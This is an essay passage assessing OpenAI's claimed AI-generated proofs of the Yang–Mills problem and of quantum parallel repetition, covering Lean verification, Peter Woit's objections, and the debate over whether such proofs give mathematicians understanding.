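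The committee verified a claim without following the proof. Its members had to know Yang–Mills theory well enough to recognise when a definition fell short of it, but they did not have to know why the theorem is true. This lets experts verify considerably more claims, but it does not help people outside physics, who could not have seen that the first theorem was too weak. OpenAI had convened the committee, which might have made the verdict less persuasive, but once the code was public, anyone with the right knowledge could repeat the check.

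Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, disputes that the result is what the prize problem asks for. When OpenAI made its announcement, he complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the company did not say exactly what it meant by the existence of the theory. After the committee released the code, he objected more specifically to how the proof reaches its conclusion.

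Mathematicians often construct a theory of this kind as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. A compactness argument can show that some selection from the sequence converges to a limit, but not that the limit is unique or has the desired properties. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so some selection from it must converge. But the odd-numbered terms converge to 0 and the even-numbered terms to 1.

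The official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of existence by compactness unless other methods also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper says it does not prove a mass gap or show that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

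The committee reached the opposite conclusion, that the model had solved the first part of the problem, and one of its members is Jaffe, who helped to write the exclusion. The committee's stronger tests partly answer Woit, because they concern the theory that the proof constructs and not merely whether some limit exists. But the committee did not mention the exclusion in its statement of 25 November or explain why it would not apply. Until it does, Woit's objection is a reason to doubt that the result is half of the prize problem, though not a reason to doubt the formal theorem.

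The same statement accompanied the release of the rest of OpenAI's material, which the committee marked as unassessed. OpenAI had announced that this material included a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit objects that the proposed theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If he is right, even a perfect formal proof about the proposed theory would not support OpenAI's claim.

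Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but did not expect it to change how physicists work. It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

### Proof and understanding

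In September 2026 twenty-five leading mathematicians argued in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Mint reports that they warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also complained that AI companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. Bastounis and colleagues, who describe the signatories as Fields medallists, give the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Mathematicians want to know whether it is true, but they also hope that the ideas in a proof would help with many other questions. A correct Lean proof that nobody could read would settle whether the hypothesis is true without giving mathematicians those ideas.

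In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen described how this feels to an expert. The problem concerns games in which two players share quantum particles but cannot communicate. If they cannot always win one game, their chance of winning many copies at once should fall as the number of copies grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least at a modest rate. Whether it falls exponentially had been one of his favourite open problems, and in August 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it does.

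Yuen thought he could perhaps check all the calculations in an afternoon. But he did not understand why anyone would have tried this approach, what else it could prove, or what it revealed about quantum information. The paper covered routine preparation at length and then introduced its crucial step without comment. He wrote that the Lean proof gave him no understanding either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, so the poor explanation was not due to the model alone.

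The letter and Yuen's essay are about whether people understand the proofs, which is a separate question from whether the model does. A mathematician who understands a proof perfectly can still explain it badly, so an unreadable paper is only weak evidence against its author's understanding. Yuen spent an hour questioning ChatGPT and found the answers frustrating, but OpenAI had used an internal version of a later model to find the proof.

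Producing such a proof is arguably evidence of understanding. Hardy thought that Ramanujan did not understand the theory of primes because he had not mastered its proofs. A model that proves a new theorem has produced what Ramanujan could not. It has also drawn a long series of correct inferences in a new case, which is close to what Alison Hills requires for understanding. Nobody could find a million lines of valid Lean by trying symbols at random, and the model could not have copied the whole proof if nobody had written one before.

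This is a strong argument that the model can reason generally about these definitions, but a weaker one that it understands how the subject fits together. A model using Lean can discard every attempt that Lean rejects, so it may reach a proof after many mistakes that a solver with a better understanding would not have made. It may also take the main idea from someone else. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted by Head Topics, thinks the Yang–Mills result shows what language models can do when someone has fixed the target and a strategy already exists. He distinguishes this from choosing the right principles to begin with.

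Mathematicians could get better evidence by asking the model about variants of the problem. In the cubic example, they could ask whether the theorem would still hold if the last term were 0.9 instead of 1. It would not, because p(1) would be −0.1. Someone who sees that the curve just touches zero at x = 1 can answer at once and add that the theorem holds exactly when the last term is at least 1. A solver that had merely memorised the original proof would be less likely to know this. Lean could check the answers, even for variants the examiner could not solve, as long as the examiner could state them correctly.

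An examiner might ask which assumptions a proof about Yang–Mills theory could do without, or where it would fail if space had another dimension. Outside mathematicians could not ask the model that produced the 722 manuscripts such questions, because OpenAI had published the results but not the model.
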